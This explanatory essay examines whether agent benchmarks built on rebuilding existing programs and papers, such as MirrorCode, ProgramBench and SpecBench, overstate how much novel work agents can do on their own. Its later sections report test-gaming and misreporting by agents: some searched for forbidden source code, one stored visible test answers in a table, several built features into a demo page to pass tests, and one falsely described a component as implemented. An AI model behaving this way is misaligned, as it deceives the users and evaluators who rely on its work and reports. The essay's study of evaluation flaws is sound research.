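# Do agent evaluations built on reproducing existing artifacts overstate autonomous novel work?

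## What reproduction tasks are and what is inferred from them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, write files, read the results and carry on, sometimes for days. Researchers and AI companies find out what agents can do by setting them tasks and scoring the results. In many of the longest tasks, the agent has to rebuild something that already exists, because evaluators can then check the result against the original. People then cite the scores as evidence of how much an agent could do alone on a project nobody has done before. Forecasts of AI systems that carry out AI research depend on that broader ability, and so do parts of the large AI companies' safety policies.

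Two tasks from 2026 show the difference. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents the documentation and a compiled copy of ripgrep, a command-line tool that searches files for text, and asked them to write new source code that behaves the same way. The agents could run the tool but not look inside it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) includes a version of the instructions for such tasks. The instructions forbid any search for the original code, "even if you recognize what the executable is", and warn that the record of a cheating run will be posted on an online "wall of shame".

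Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent a question from a machine-learning paper that was not yet public. The agent had to design a detector for changes in the character of the data reaching a tabular foundation model (a general-purpose model for making predictions from tables). It had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to the open web. It had no original to compare its work with and had to choose the experiments, decide what would count as an answer, and judge when it had one. One of the unpublished paper's authors then graded the result.

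### The vocabulary of agent tests

"Agent" has no widely accepted definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. Yang and colleagues use a minimal one, a language model plus a scaffold, which is the software around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the scaffold's parts as prompts, tools and control logic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a more demanding definition, which requires planning, adapting over many uncertain steps, and acting "with little to no human oversight". A system can meet the minimal definition while people still choose its goals and divide its work into smaller tasks, so calling it an agent doesn't show that it is autonomous.

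The scaffold also affects what a score measures. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but valid rules for selecting data with a strong one. A heavily scaffolded task tests whether the agent can carry out and adapt a method that somebody else has worked out, while an open task tests whether it can discover one itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, used to test many models on the same work. A reference artifact is an existing thing that the agent must reproduce, such as a program, a published study, a software patch or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). A reproduction task is any task with a reference artifact, whether or not the agent is allowed to see how people made the original. A novel task is one whose answer nobody had produced, or at least published,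 by the time evaluators tested the model. A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score. In an open-ended task, the agent must decide what to attempt, what would count as success and when to stop.

Contamination is a model's exposure to a task's answer, either in training or during the test. A model's training data includes nothing published after its training cutoff, so the model can't have seen an answer published later during training. But an agent with web access may still find that answer while it works.

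### Known or new, checkable or not

Tests differ in whether the answer was public beforehand and in whether a program can check the agent's answer. These properties are separate, and evaluators have built tests with every combination.

Rebuilding a program is the clearest example of a task with a known answer that a program can check. Besides ProgramBench, one such benchmark is MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that measures what agents can do. Its scoring software compares the output of the agent's program with the original's, character by character. Published research is harder to check. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. No simple program can tell whether a replication is faithful, so the researchers worked with the papers' authors to break each paper into small requirements,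 and a second language model judged the agent's work against them. Unlike these papers, the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* had no known solution when Epoch AI set them, but a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution.

| | A program can score the result | Scoring takes a person or a model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| An answer was already public | Rebuild a command-line tool (ProgramBench, MirrorCode) | Replicate a published machine-learning paper (PaperBench) |
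| No answer was public | Construct a mathematical object that nobody has found (FrontierMath's open problems) | Answer the research question of an unpublished paper (Kirgis and colleagues) |

A task can require a novel result without being open-ended. One of the FrontierMath problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a candidate in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The answer would be new, but the agent does not have to decide what counts as success.

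Conversely, some familiar tasks can't be fully specified. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude run a small office shop with real customers and real money. Nobody could have given the agent a complete description of a well-run shop.

Yang and colleagues call the software design in their benchmark "open-ended" because the agent picks the language, the file layout and the algorithms, but the agent does not choose how the finished program must behave.

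An agent that constructs a new mathematical object has done something new, but it has not shown that it can pick a worthwhile question. Failing at a research project also does not rule out that an agent can find new things when a program can check whether it has succeeded. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that discoveries by AI systems are trustworthy where a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, determines what counts as a discovery. Most of their survey is about what could replace a verifier in fields that do not have one.

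### What an existing artifact gives the agent

Most obviously, a reproduction task gives the agent a settled goal. Epoch AI describes the original program, its documentation and the example tests as "a precise specification" of how the agent's software should behave. People who commission new software seldom have such a specification, and much of their work is finding out what they want in cases they had not thought of. The difference is even larger in research, where, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent cannot choose its hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question by raising a fixed score. Replicating a published paper falls between these cases. The agent knows what to replicate, but Starace and colleagues withheld the grading criteria, so it had to infer which details mattered.

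The original also gives the agent a way to check its progress. In MirrorCode, the agent can run the original on any input and see the correct output (a program that it can run but not read is called an oracle). It can also score its code against a set of visible tests without ending the session. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, explains that an agent that can test every change can recover from bad decisions, so its mistakes seldom make the project fail. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. The post estimates that this horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's general task suite. The estimate is one researcher's reading of demonstrations and personal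 trials, and it doesn't separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of needing few new ideas.

A reproduction task is also known to be possible, because somebody wrote the original program, so an agent that keeps trying is not attempting something impossible. Models seem to be sensitive to whether a task looks feasible. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's prompt for one successful proof told the model not to dismiss the problem as unlikely to yield because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes reasoning models putting less effort into puzzles that they appeared to treat as unsolvable. Those were older models on toy puzzles, and the amount of text a model generates does not directly show what it believes. Neither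 source compares agents that know a task is feasible with agents that do not, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Finally, the agent may remember the answer or be able to find it. ProgramBench and MirrorCode draw on open-source software, and Epoch AI acknowledges on its *MirrorCode* page that models have probably seen the original code in training. A model might recall the code itself or only how such programs are usually organised, which would still help. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access in a side experiment, some agents looked up the source code despite explicit instructions not to.

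A task can offer some of these four aids without the others. Reproducing a program whose source code had never been public would offer all of them except the remembered answer. An unsolved mathematical problem with a checking program offers a settled goal and a check, but no remembered answer and no assurance that a solution can be found.

### Why evaluators use reproduction tasks all the same

Evaluators use reproduction tasks in large part because they save time and money. Kirgis and colleagues, who want more open-ended tests, grant that automatic checking is "objective, repeatable, and cheap to scale". Their own method took experts days of reviewing and covered two papers. Yang and colleagues needed only public code that compiles into a working program, because an agent wrote the tests by probing the original. This produced 248,853 tests across 200 tasks. Paper replication saves less,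 since Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on the grading criteria for each paper. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, and their model judge cost about $66 per attempt.

Knowing that a task is feasible helps the evaluator as well as the agent. If an agent cannot rebuild a program that people have built, the evaluator learns something about the agent, its scaffold or its budget. Failure on an open problem is harder to interpret because the problem may be impossible for anyone to solve.

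Existing artifacts are also realistic in size. The median original program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has about 2.7 million, and Epoch AI believes that the most complex MirrorCode tasks would take an unaided engineer months. An evaluator inventing tasks on that scale would first have to build much of the software.

Fixed tasks with fixed scoring also let evaluators compare models. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the messy, real-world evaluations they favour cannot cleanly rank agents. Evaluators run them only a few times, and results can differ more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

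Using open problems instead of reproduction tasks avoids contamination because, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* explains, the literature has no complete solution for a model to reproduce. The lack of a solution also leaves the evaluator with no known answer to grade against. Requiring that a program can check solutions makes grading easy again, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* acknowledges that this limits which unsolved problems it can include.

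### From a score to a claim about autonomy

The inference at issue starts with an agent scoring highly on reproduction tasks that would take a skilled person weeks. The first conclusion is that the agent can do weeks of work alone, and the second, drawn from the first, is that it can do new work alone.

Few people write out the whole chain, but pieces of it are common. Epoch AI introduces MirrorCode with the question "What's the largest software project AI can complete on its own?", and so presents a score for rebuilding software as a statement about software projects in general. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, covered the results under a headline about AIs completing week-long programming tasks. Yang and colleagues begin by describing people who use models to turn ideas into software, but they test agents on existing programs, for which someone else has already supplied the idea.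 Starace and colleagues go furthest, offering replication scores as a measure of "model autonomy" for OpenAI's safety framework and of related abilities for Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Such frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards.

A high score on a reproduction task may not show that an agent can do long work alone, because the agent can check its progress as it goes. A commenter on the post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that, given ready-made tests and a working original, a large team of people who each knew little about the project could finish it. Each would pick a failing test, look up the correct behaviour in the original, fix the code and check that nothing else had broken. On this view, the agent has shown that it can do many short jobs that add up to a long one. The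 post's author broadly agreed, but replied that such an agent might still speed up AI research a lot if enough of that research can be split up in the same way. I think the objection changes what the score measures but doesn't make the score worthless.

Memorization can weaken the same inference. Estimates of human working time assume an engineer who has never seen the source code, so if the model remembers part of it, the estimate overstates how much the agent worked out for itself. Memorization further weakens the inference from long tasks to new work, because new work offers nothing to remember. Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to code the model has never seen. Even if they do, the agent would still be reproducing an existing program, with its behaviour settled and a working copy to consult.

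Reproduction tasks have a settled goal that is known to be feasible. This weakens inferences about long work less than inferences about new work, because many long jobs, such as moving a working program to another programming language, also come with a clear specification. In new work, somebody has to decide what to build and whether it can be built, and if a person makes those decisions, the agent has not done the work alone. How much this weakens the inference depends on the kind of new work. A mathematical problem with a checking program supplies the goal, but a research question like the one Kirgis and colleagues set leaves most of these decisions to the agent.

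Benchmark scores can also understate ability. Kapoor and colleagues note that this happens when budgets are small or when an agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA. Reproduction adds another difficulty, because an agent solving a MirrorCode task must match the original program on every test, including any unintended quirks that a new program could leave out.

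## Rebuilding a program from its observable behaviour

A command-line program, which people operate by typing instructions, is unusually easy to copy and check because nearly everything it does for its user appears as printed text or as a file. An evaluator can run the copy and the original on the same input and compare the results without judging the code itself. Two groups built benchmarks this way in the spring of 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, and tested some of the same models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench, although both gave it essentially the same instruction, to write a program that does what an existing one does.

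### From a public repository to a sealed task

Yang and colleagues started each ProgramBench task from a public code repository, usually written in C, C++, Go or Rust. Programmers compile code in these languages into a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. An AI agent worked out how to compile each project and saved the commands.

A test-writing agent then explored the original program. It could read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, and it turned what it observed into checks on a program's output. It also measured which lines of source code its tests ran and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. One test for zstd, a compression tool, compresses 4,096 random bytes and confirms that zstd accepts the compressed file as valid. It then corrupts one byte in the middle and confirms that zstd reports an error. The researchers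 discarded every test that the original program ever failed and every test that a dummy program could pass.

Removing the source code was difficult. In early versions, an agent compiled the program and deleted the source, but it often missed files left over from the build, and the agents attempting the task found them. The team ended up compiling the program in one container (a sealed-off software environment) and copying only the executable into another. The agent under test can run this file but has no permission to read it, so the file serves as an oracle for the program's behaviour. The agent also gets the documentation, minus implementation details, and sample images, recordings or specialised files that it would struggle to make itself. It has no internet connection and no record of the project's history.

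The agent submits source code and a script that compiles it. Before running the hidden tests, the researchers delete any copy of the original program from the submission, so the agent can't pass with code that just calls that program.

Epoch AI and METR follow much the same steps for MirrorCode, but they give the agent far more feedback. Their tests come from the original programs' test suites, real data and cases written with a language model's help. The agent sees most of these tests and can score its code against them while it works. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden until grading, because an agent that saw every test could store the expected outputs in a table instead of writing a working program. Grading happens in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original program. Epoch AI tested these defences by instructing agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

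### MirrorCode and the gotree run

Epoch AI and METR announced early results for four programs in April 2026 under the title "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the full set of 25 as a benchmark for "real-world software engineering".

Claude Opus 4.7 led the June results with a solve rate of 56%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. A run counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including the hidden ones. Failed runs typically passed 90% or more of the tests. Import AI quotes an estimate by the benchmark's creators that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

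Seventeen of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. These counts look better than any single model's solve rate because they take the best of many attempts by several models. The agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

Two accounts of the largest programs seem to conflict but may both be right. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the largest of the three size classes, while according to the passage in Import AI, Opus 4.7 reimplemented pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Epoch AI also calls a program "reimplemented" when the copy is nearly perfect, and such a copy may not count as solving the task.

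It uses the word that way for gotree, its main example. Gotree is a toolkit for phylogenetic trees, the diagrams biologists use to show how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI explains in a note that the best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one unusual case in a niche command for changing date annotations. Gotree is MirrorCode's best-known success, but it counts as a failure under MirrorCode's own pass mark and adds nothing to the 56%.

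The length of the original program can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. The 16,000 lines in gotree average about 400 for each of its 40 commands. If the commands work mostly independently, gotree is more like a collection of small programs, and the agent had less to keep consistent than in a single program of that length. Line counts are even less informative for qsv_select, another MirrorCode target, which selects and reorders the columns of a table. It is listed at 87,000 lines, presumably because that figure includes the larger toolkit it belongs to.

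Epoch AI also runs a regularly updated leaderboard, but its scores aren't directly comparable to the 56% that Opus 4.7 scored in the June paper. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents rebuild each one in two languages, usually Go and the less common Ada, with three attempts per language. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and last up to seven days. The June paper covered all 25 programs and up to six languages. It set no time limit and allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the large programs. Leaving out the small, easier programs lowers scores, while giving the medium ones ten times as many tokens may raise them. The seven-day limit would also have cut short a 19-day, $2,600 run on one of the largest tasks.

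### What "2 to 17 weeks" measures

Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the gotree task. This estimate is for the same job the agent had, writing a program that behaves like gotree with the original available to consult. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would make the agent 6 to 49 times as fast as the engineer.

The estimate leaves out the time it took to invent gotree. Somebody had to work out which operations on trees biologists would want, divide them into commands, choose the options for each and decide how to handle malformed input files. That work may have involved false starts and features nobody used. When the agent begins, all of these decisions have been made, and it can look them up by running the program.

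Figures from ProgramBench give a rough sense of how much the effort of developing a program can differ from the effort of rebuilding it. The median project is 7.9 years old and has 646 recorded changes by 22 contributors. Yang and colleagues suggest that rebuilding an average project could take a person or team days, weeks or months, though they ran no trials with people. A project's age is a poor measure of the work involved, since open-source projects can sit untouched for months. Still, "weeks of work" in reports about gotree means weeks of rebuilding, and nobody has estimated how long an agent would take to create gotree without an existing version to copy.

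Some of those weeks would also go to work that has little value outside the benchmark. One engineer who attempted several MirrorCode tasks to provide a human comparison could not recall ever getting a perfect score, even with a tool that automatically generated unusual inputs. The engineer described having to wreck a tidy design to reproduce the odd values of a buggy original. Someone building a new tree toolkit would skip this work, so the estimate for a perfect copy may overstate the time needed to write something equally useful from a good specification.

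### ProgramBench from May to October

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published ProgramBench on May 6, 2026, with results for nine models on 200 programs. Each run could last up to 1,000 steps and six hours. No model passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% of programs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, and the other six models never did.

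The number of fully solved tasks stayed at zero for about a week, until GPT-5.5 passed every test for cmatrix, a program that plays an animation in the terminal. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), ProgramBench's lead author John Yang called cmatrix one of the easiest tasks and guessed that a model might solve 80% of the benchmark in 12 to 18 months.

By October, the best result was from Claude Opus 5.5, which had solved 37 tasks (18.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 141 (70.5%). Five months earlier, in May, the best results on these measures were zero and six. This improvement contradicts any conclusion from the May results that agents couldn't build software from scratch.

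### Why Opus 4.7 scored 56% on one and zero on the other

| | MirrorCode (June 2026 paper) | ProgramBench (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limits per run | 1 billion tokens, more for large programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Programming language | Evaluators assign it | Agent chooses it |
| Pass mark | All tests | All tests, with 95% as a second measure |
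| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% solved | 0% solved, 3% at the 95% mark |

The visible tests are probably the biggest cause of the difference. Agents in both benchmarks can run the original program to get the correct output for any input, so in principle they have access to the same information. But on MirrorCode, an agent can also see from the example tests when its program is still wrong and which kinds of input matter. On ProgramBench, it has to think up the inputs itself, notice when the outputs differ and judge when it has tried enough. In the Snorkel AI interview, Yang described ProgramBench as a test of curiosity, because even an excellent programmer will fail if they probe too little.

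The agents in ProgramBench tended to stop early. Yang and colleagues found that they submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Only 1.9% ran out of time, and one run reached the step limit. The researchers conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. That seems right, but the agents used very little of what the limits allowed. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program. GPT-5.4 spent 33 cents, issued a median of 17 commands and typically wrote nearly all its code in one go.

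The gotree run cost $251, about 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench run, and its 14 hours would have exceeded the six-hour limit. Gotree is larger than most ProgramBench programs, which explains some of the extra cost. Even so, a run that stops after $4 doesn't show what the agent could do with $250. Yang and colleagues deliberately limited elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, by giving every model the same minimal scaffold. This helps when comparing models, but it makes a score of zero weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

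Program size only partly explains why models fail on ProgramBench. They did worse on very large and intricate programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. But the benchmark's median program is only about half as long as gotree, and its shortest has 212 lines. In the results published at release, no model fully reproduced even the short ones.

A pass mark of 100% is harsh when there are hundreds of tests. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 770 tests in a median ProgramBench task is then 0.999^770, or about 46%. For a suite of 2,001 tests, like gotree's, it is about 14%. Real failures tend to cluster, since one bug can break many related tests, so the true penalty is usually smaller. A 95% mark allows up to 38 failures out of 770. In October, 104 of the 200 programs fell between the two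 marks for Opus 5.5. Counting them as successes raises the share of programs the model can rebuild from less than a fifth to more than two-thirds.

Yang and colleagues defend the strict mark because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Sometimes it does, but sometimes the test fails only on an odd case involving date annotations, and neither percentage distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

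Both benchmarks require 100%, though, so the pass mark alone can't explain why their first results differed. It matters in combination with hidden tests, because an agent that can see most of the tests can find and fix its last few failures, while one that sees none has no way of knowing those failures exist.

The strictness of the tests also has a large effect on scores. Yang and colleagues ran an automatic check for weak tests, such as those that only confirm that a program finished without crashing, and had the test-writing agent revise them. On the same programs, four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the revised tests than on tests written without this step, but their ranking did not change. Changing the tests may therefore preserve a ranking while greatly changing the scores, which people quote as measures of ability.

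### Is a perfect score possible?

Soon after the release, a critic argued that models were failing ProgramBench because it was impossible. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it could test behaviour that an agent with only the program and its documentation would never think to try. In the extreme case, no sensible amount of probing would uncover a back door in a program that acts normally until somebody types a secret phrase.

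The critic's real example was seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Two of its subcommands, including one that finds runs of a repeated letter, appeared in the hidden tests but not in the documentation the agent received. According to the critic, the test-writing agent knew they were undocumented.

Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their audit of all 200 tasks found no tests that used options or subcommands missing from the documentation. They also identified five programs where tests could plausibly depend on accidents of implementation, such as how decimals are rounded, and found no such tests. More generally, they argue that an agent can discover any behaviour a test checks by running the same command on the original program. They therefore say that obscure behaviour makes a task difficult but not infeasible.

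The audit and the critic contradict each other about seqtk. The general defence doesn't resolve the disagreement, because an agent can only run a command it has thought of. If a subcommand's name appears nowhere, the agent has to guess it or remember it from training, so a test of that subcommand rewards memorization more than skill.

One test of this kind makes a 100% score on that task practically impossible but hardly affects the 95% measure. The October results are consistent with this. They show that at least 37 tasks are possible, so the benchmark as a whole is not impossible, but they don't show how many of the other 163 contain a test that no agent could reasonably pass. Yang recalled in the Snorkel AI interview that people had also called SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark on fixing reported software bugs, impossible when it came out.

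A weaker complaint came from a commenter who noticed that one task listed 79 tests, about a tenth of its total, that the original program fails. But the list marks those tests as ignored, which is how the researchers' filtering is supposed to handle them.

MirrorCode addressed the problem earlier, by choosing programs that a person could feasibly rebuild under similar conditions. It favoured programs whose documentation and behaviour already came close to a specification. Yang and colleagues rejected this approach because they found the line between meaningful behaviour and accidental detail too subjective. They point out that whether the eighth decimal place of a result matters depends on whether the program is used to steer a satellite. MirrorCode's approach makes its tasks fairer but biases the benchmark towards well-specified software, on which agents could be expected to do best.

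*ProgramBench Vetted*, from the outside company Vetto, tries to fix the problems while keeping the format. It is a separate set of 50 tasks built on the same premise, so its scores don't correct ProgramBench's. For each program, five leading models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts, and a further step removes redundant tests. Some agents then look for unfair tests and leaked information, others repair what they can, and others try to cheat, before people make the final decisions.

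The faults that Vetto set out to remove would distort scores in both directions. Unfair tests make scores too low, while loopholes and tests that give most of the credit for copying a program's surface make them too high. Duplicate tests can do either, since they count the same success or failure several times.

Gaps in the tests can also inflate an agent's score. ProgramBench's tests exercise 79.7% of a program's source lines on average, which is more than many projects' own tests do. For Doxygen, which produces documentation from code, they exercise only 13%, so an agent could leave out much of what Doxygen does and still get a perfect score.

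Other causes of low scores are unrelated to the tests. Yang agrees that consulting a language manual or a programming forum would be legitimate and useful, but ProgramBench blocks the whole internet because some models used it to look up the source code. A programmer doing the same job at work would have those references. Safeguards can also interfere. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside testers who couldn't readily tell whether they were testing Anthropic's Fable 5 or a lesser model answering under the same name. On ProgramBench the fallback rate was 100%, so a score obtained that way would not have measured what Fable 5 could do.

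### When the agent can read the original code

If working out the original's behaviour were the main difficulty, agents should do much better once they can read the source code. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the complete source code of 21 programs and asked them to translate each into another programming language. The agents had four hours per program and could not see the tests.

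The translations passed an average of 91.3% of the tests on programs with fewer than 10,000 lines, but 15.3% on programs with more than 50,000 lines, a drop Li and colleagues call a "scaling collapse". The higher average comes from only three programs, one of which has 14 lines. The lower one is harder to dismiss because it covers 11 substantial programs.

The agents again used little of the time available to them. The average run took between 16 and 39 minutes, depending on the agent, even though more than half of the programs exceed 50,000 lines. Such short runs make it hard to tell whether the agents couldn't manage a large translation or just stopped long before finishing one. The scaffold also affected the results. GPT-5.2 passed 30.4% of the tests when run in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, and 43% in an open-source alternative.

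GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are older than the models in the first MirrorCode and ProgramBench results, so their low scores on large programs are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The scores still show that being able to see the whole answer does not guarantee a high score on a reproduction task, since an agent also has to keep working through a long task and check its work as it goes.

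### What the agent still has to decide

In ProgramBench the agent designs the program's internal structure, which can be quite different from the original's. For example, GPT-5.5 solved cmatrix in Python, although the original is in another language. MirrorCode gives the agent somewhat less freedom, because the evaluators assign the language and the agent can't download ready-made components. In RepoMod-Bench the agent can copy the original's structure.

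None of the three lets the agent decide anything that a user would notice. The original program determines the features, command names, output format and wording of error messages. An agent that reported an error in a better way would lose marks.

The agent does have to discover all these features, and the four models that Yang and colleagues examined most closely spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running or inspecting the original program. The researchers compare this to a developer asking a product manager what the software should do in some situation. The comparison overstates how closely the benchmark resembles real development, because a product manager may not have thought about the question or may change their answer. The original program responds at once to any input, and the researchers kept only tests on which it responds the same way every time.

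In Import AI, Jack Clark draws a much broader conclusion from MirrorCode, suggesting that agents able to rebuild an unfamiliar program from its inputs and outputs might learn to reproduce other things they interact with, and might eventually "bootstrap their own form of industrial civilization". The rebuilt programs are good evidence that agents can work out the rules of a system by experimenting on it, at least when experiments are free, instant and repeatable. Few factories or laboratories allow such experiments, or come with documentation and a tool for scoring the copy.

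Yang makes a more modest claim in the Snorkel AI interview, calling the recreation of existing things "a good stepping stone" towards confidence that models will create something new. ProgramBench supports this better than MirrorCode in one respect, because its agents never see a test and so have to decide for themselves when the work is finished, as they would on a project with no original. In May they nearly always stopped too early. The October scores show that newer agents get much closer to a complete program before they stop, but somebody else had still defined what counted as complete.

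## What passing automated tests leaves out

When an agent can run a benchmark's automated tests while it works, as in MirrorCode, the tests guide its work as well as measure the outcome. The agent edits its code, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and edits again until they all pass. The failures therefore determine what it works on next and when it stops, and a requirement that no test covers affects neither.

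Suppose a car park charges £2 an hour, up to £12 per car per day, and its owner wants software to calculate the bills. There are three tests: a three-hour stay costs £6, a nine-hour stay costs £12, and a stay of zero hours costs nothing. One program passes by storing those three answers. Another passes by multiplying the hours by £2 and limiting each stay to £12. None of the tests covers a car that parks twice in one day. A driver who parks for five hours in the morning and another five in the evening would pay the second program's total of £20 instead of the £12 maximum in the written rule.

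Keeping some tests hidden, as MirrorCode does, exposes the program with the stored answers, but it exposes the overcharging only if one of those tests includes two stays.

### Testing features together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around errors like the overcharged driver. Each of its 30 tasks has a written specification, visible tests that each check a single feature, and held-out tests that use several features at once. For a database, the visible tests separately check the commands for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test might run one query that does all three. The specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. The researchers take the percentage of visible tests an agent's program passes and subtract the percentage of held-out tests it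 passes.

Agents using any of the models could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find the columns that its code for joining tables had brought in.

The gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests was larger on larger programs. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, while the detailed results give about 27. This figure is the growth in the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, so it describes unusually bad runs. Code size is also a weak predictor of the gap, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program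 passed every visible test but no held-out test.

Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, though none eliminated them. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, an old multiple-choice exam that separates leading models poorly. The pattern also has exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the stronger models, but it had gaps of 43 to 48 points when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

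The researchers call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning raising a score without doing what people wanted the score to measure. The term fits their most extreme case, in which an agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software managing the search kept the version with the higher visible score.

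Deliberate exploits of this sort were rare. More often, a program's parts worked separately but not together, and some of those failures look like a lack of ability. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. An agent that can see which tests its program fails and still can't fix the program isn't exploiting a loophole, but its score on single-feature tests still overstates how well the program works.

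Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The benchmark during development was the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 programs that engineers use to check commercial-grade compilers, and the finished compiler passes the full suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The torture suite doesn't check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. The 83.3% also overstates how well the compiler does outside that suite, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from it. If the compiler passed all of those, it failed about a third of the rest.

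### A perfect score without the product

Held-out tests still check only what a program does when it runs, and customers sometimes ask for more than that. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild a web component that displays tables, moving it from one programming framework, React, to another, Angular. The agents could read and run the original. The instructions asked for a library, meaning code that other programmers can build into their own applications.

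A library shows nothing on screen until an application uses it, so the study's 222 tests ran on a demonstration page. Some agents could run the tests while they worked, but they saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The three Microsoft researchers ran each of two models three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. They then inspected four features (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) to see whether the library itself implemented them.

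| | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Claude Opus 4.7: runs where the library did the work | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs where the library did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 165–189 | 3 of 3 | 148–173 | 3 of 3 |
| Tests available, with a warning that they are not the goal | 222 | 3 of 3 | 161–222 | 1 of 3 |
| Tests available, with looser instructions | 222 | 1 of 3 | 221–222 | 0 of 3 |

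In seven of the 12 runs with tests available, the agent wrote at least one of the four features directly into the demonstration page. Anyone who installed the library would have found that feature missing or untested. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run with the same perfect overall score, switching that code off made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Another GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a demonstration page with 1,758 lines of code in a single file, although the agent described the component as implemented in its closing report.

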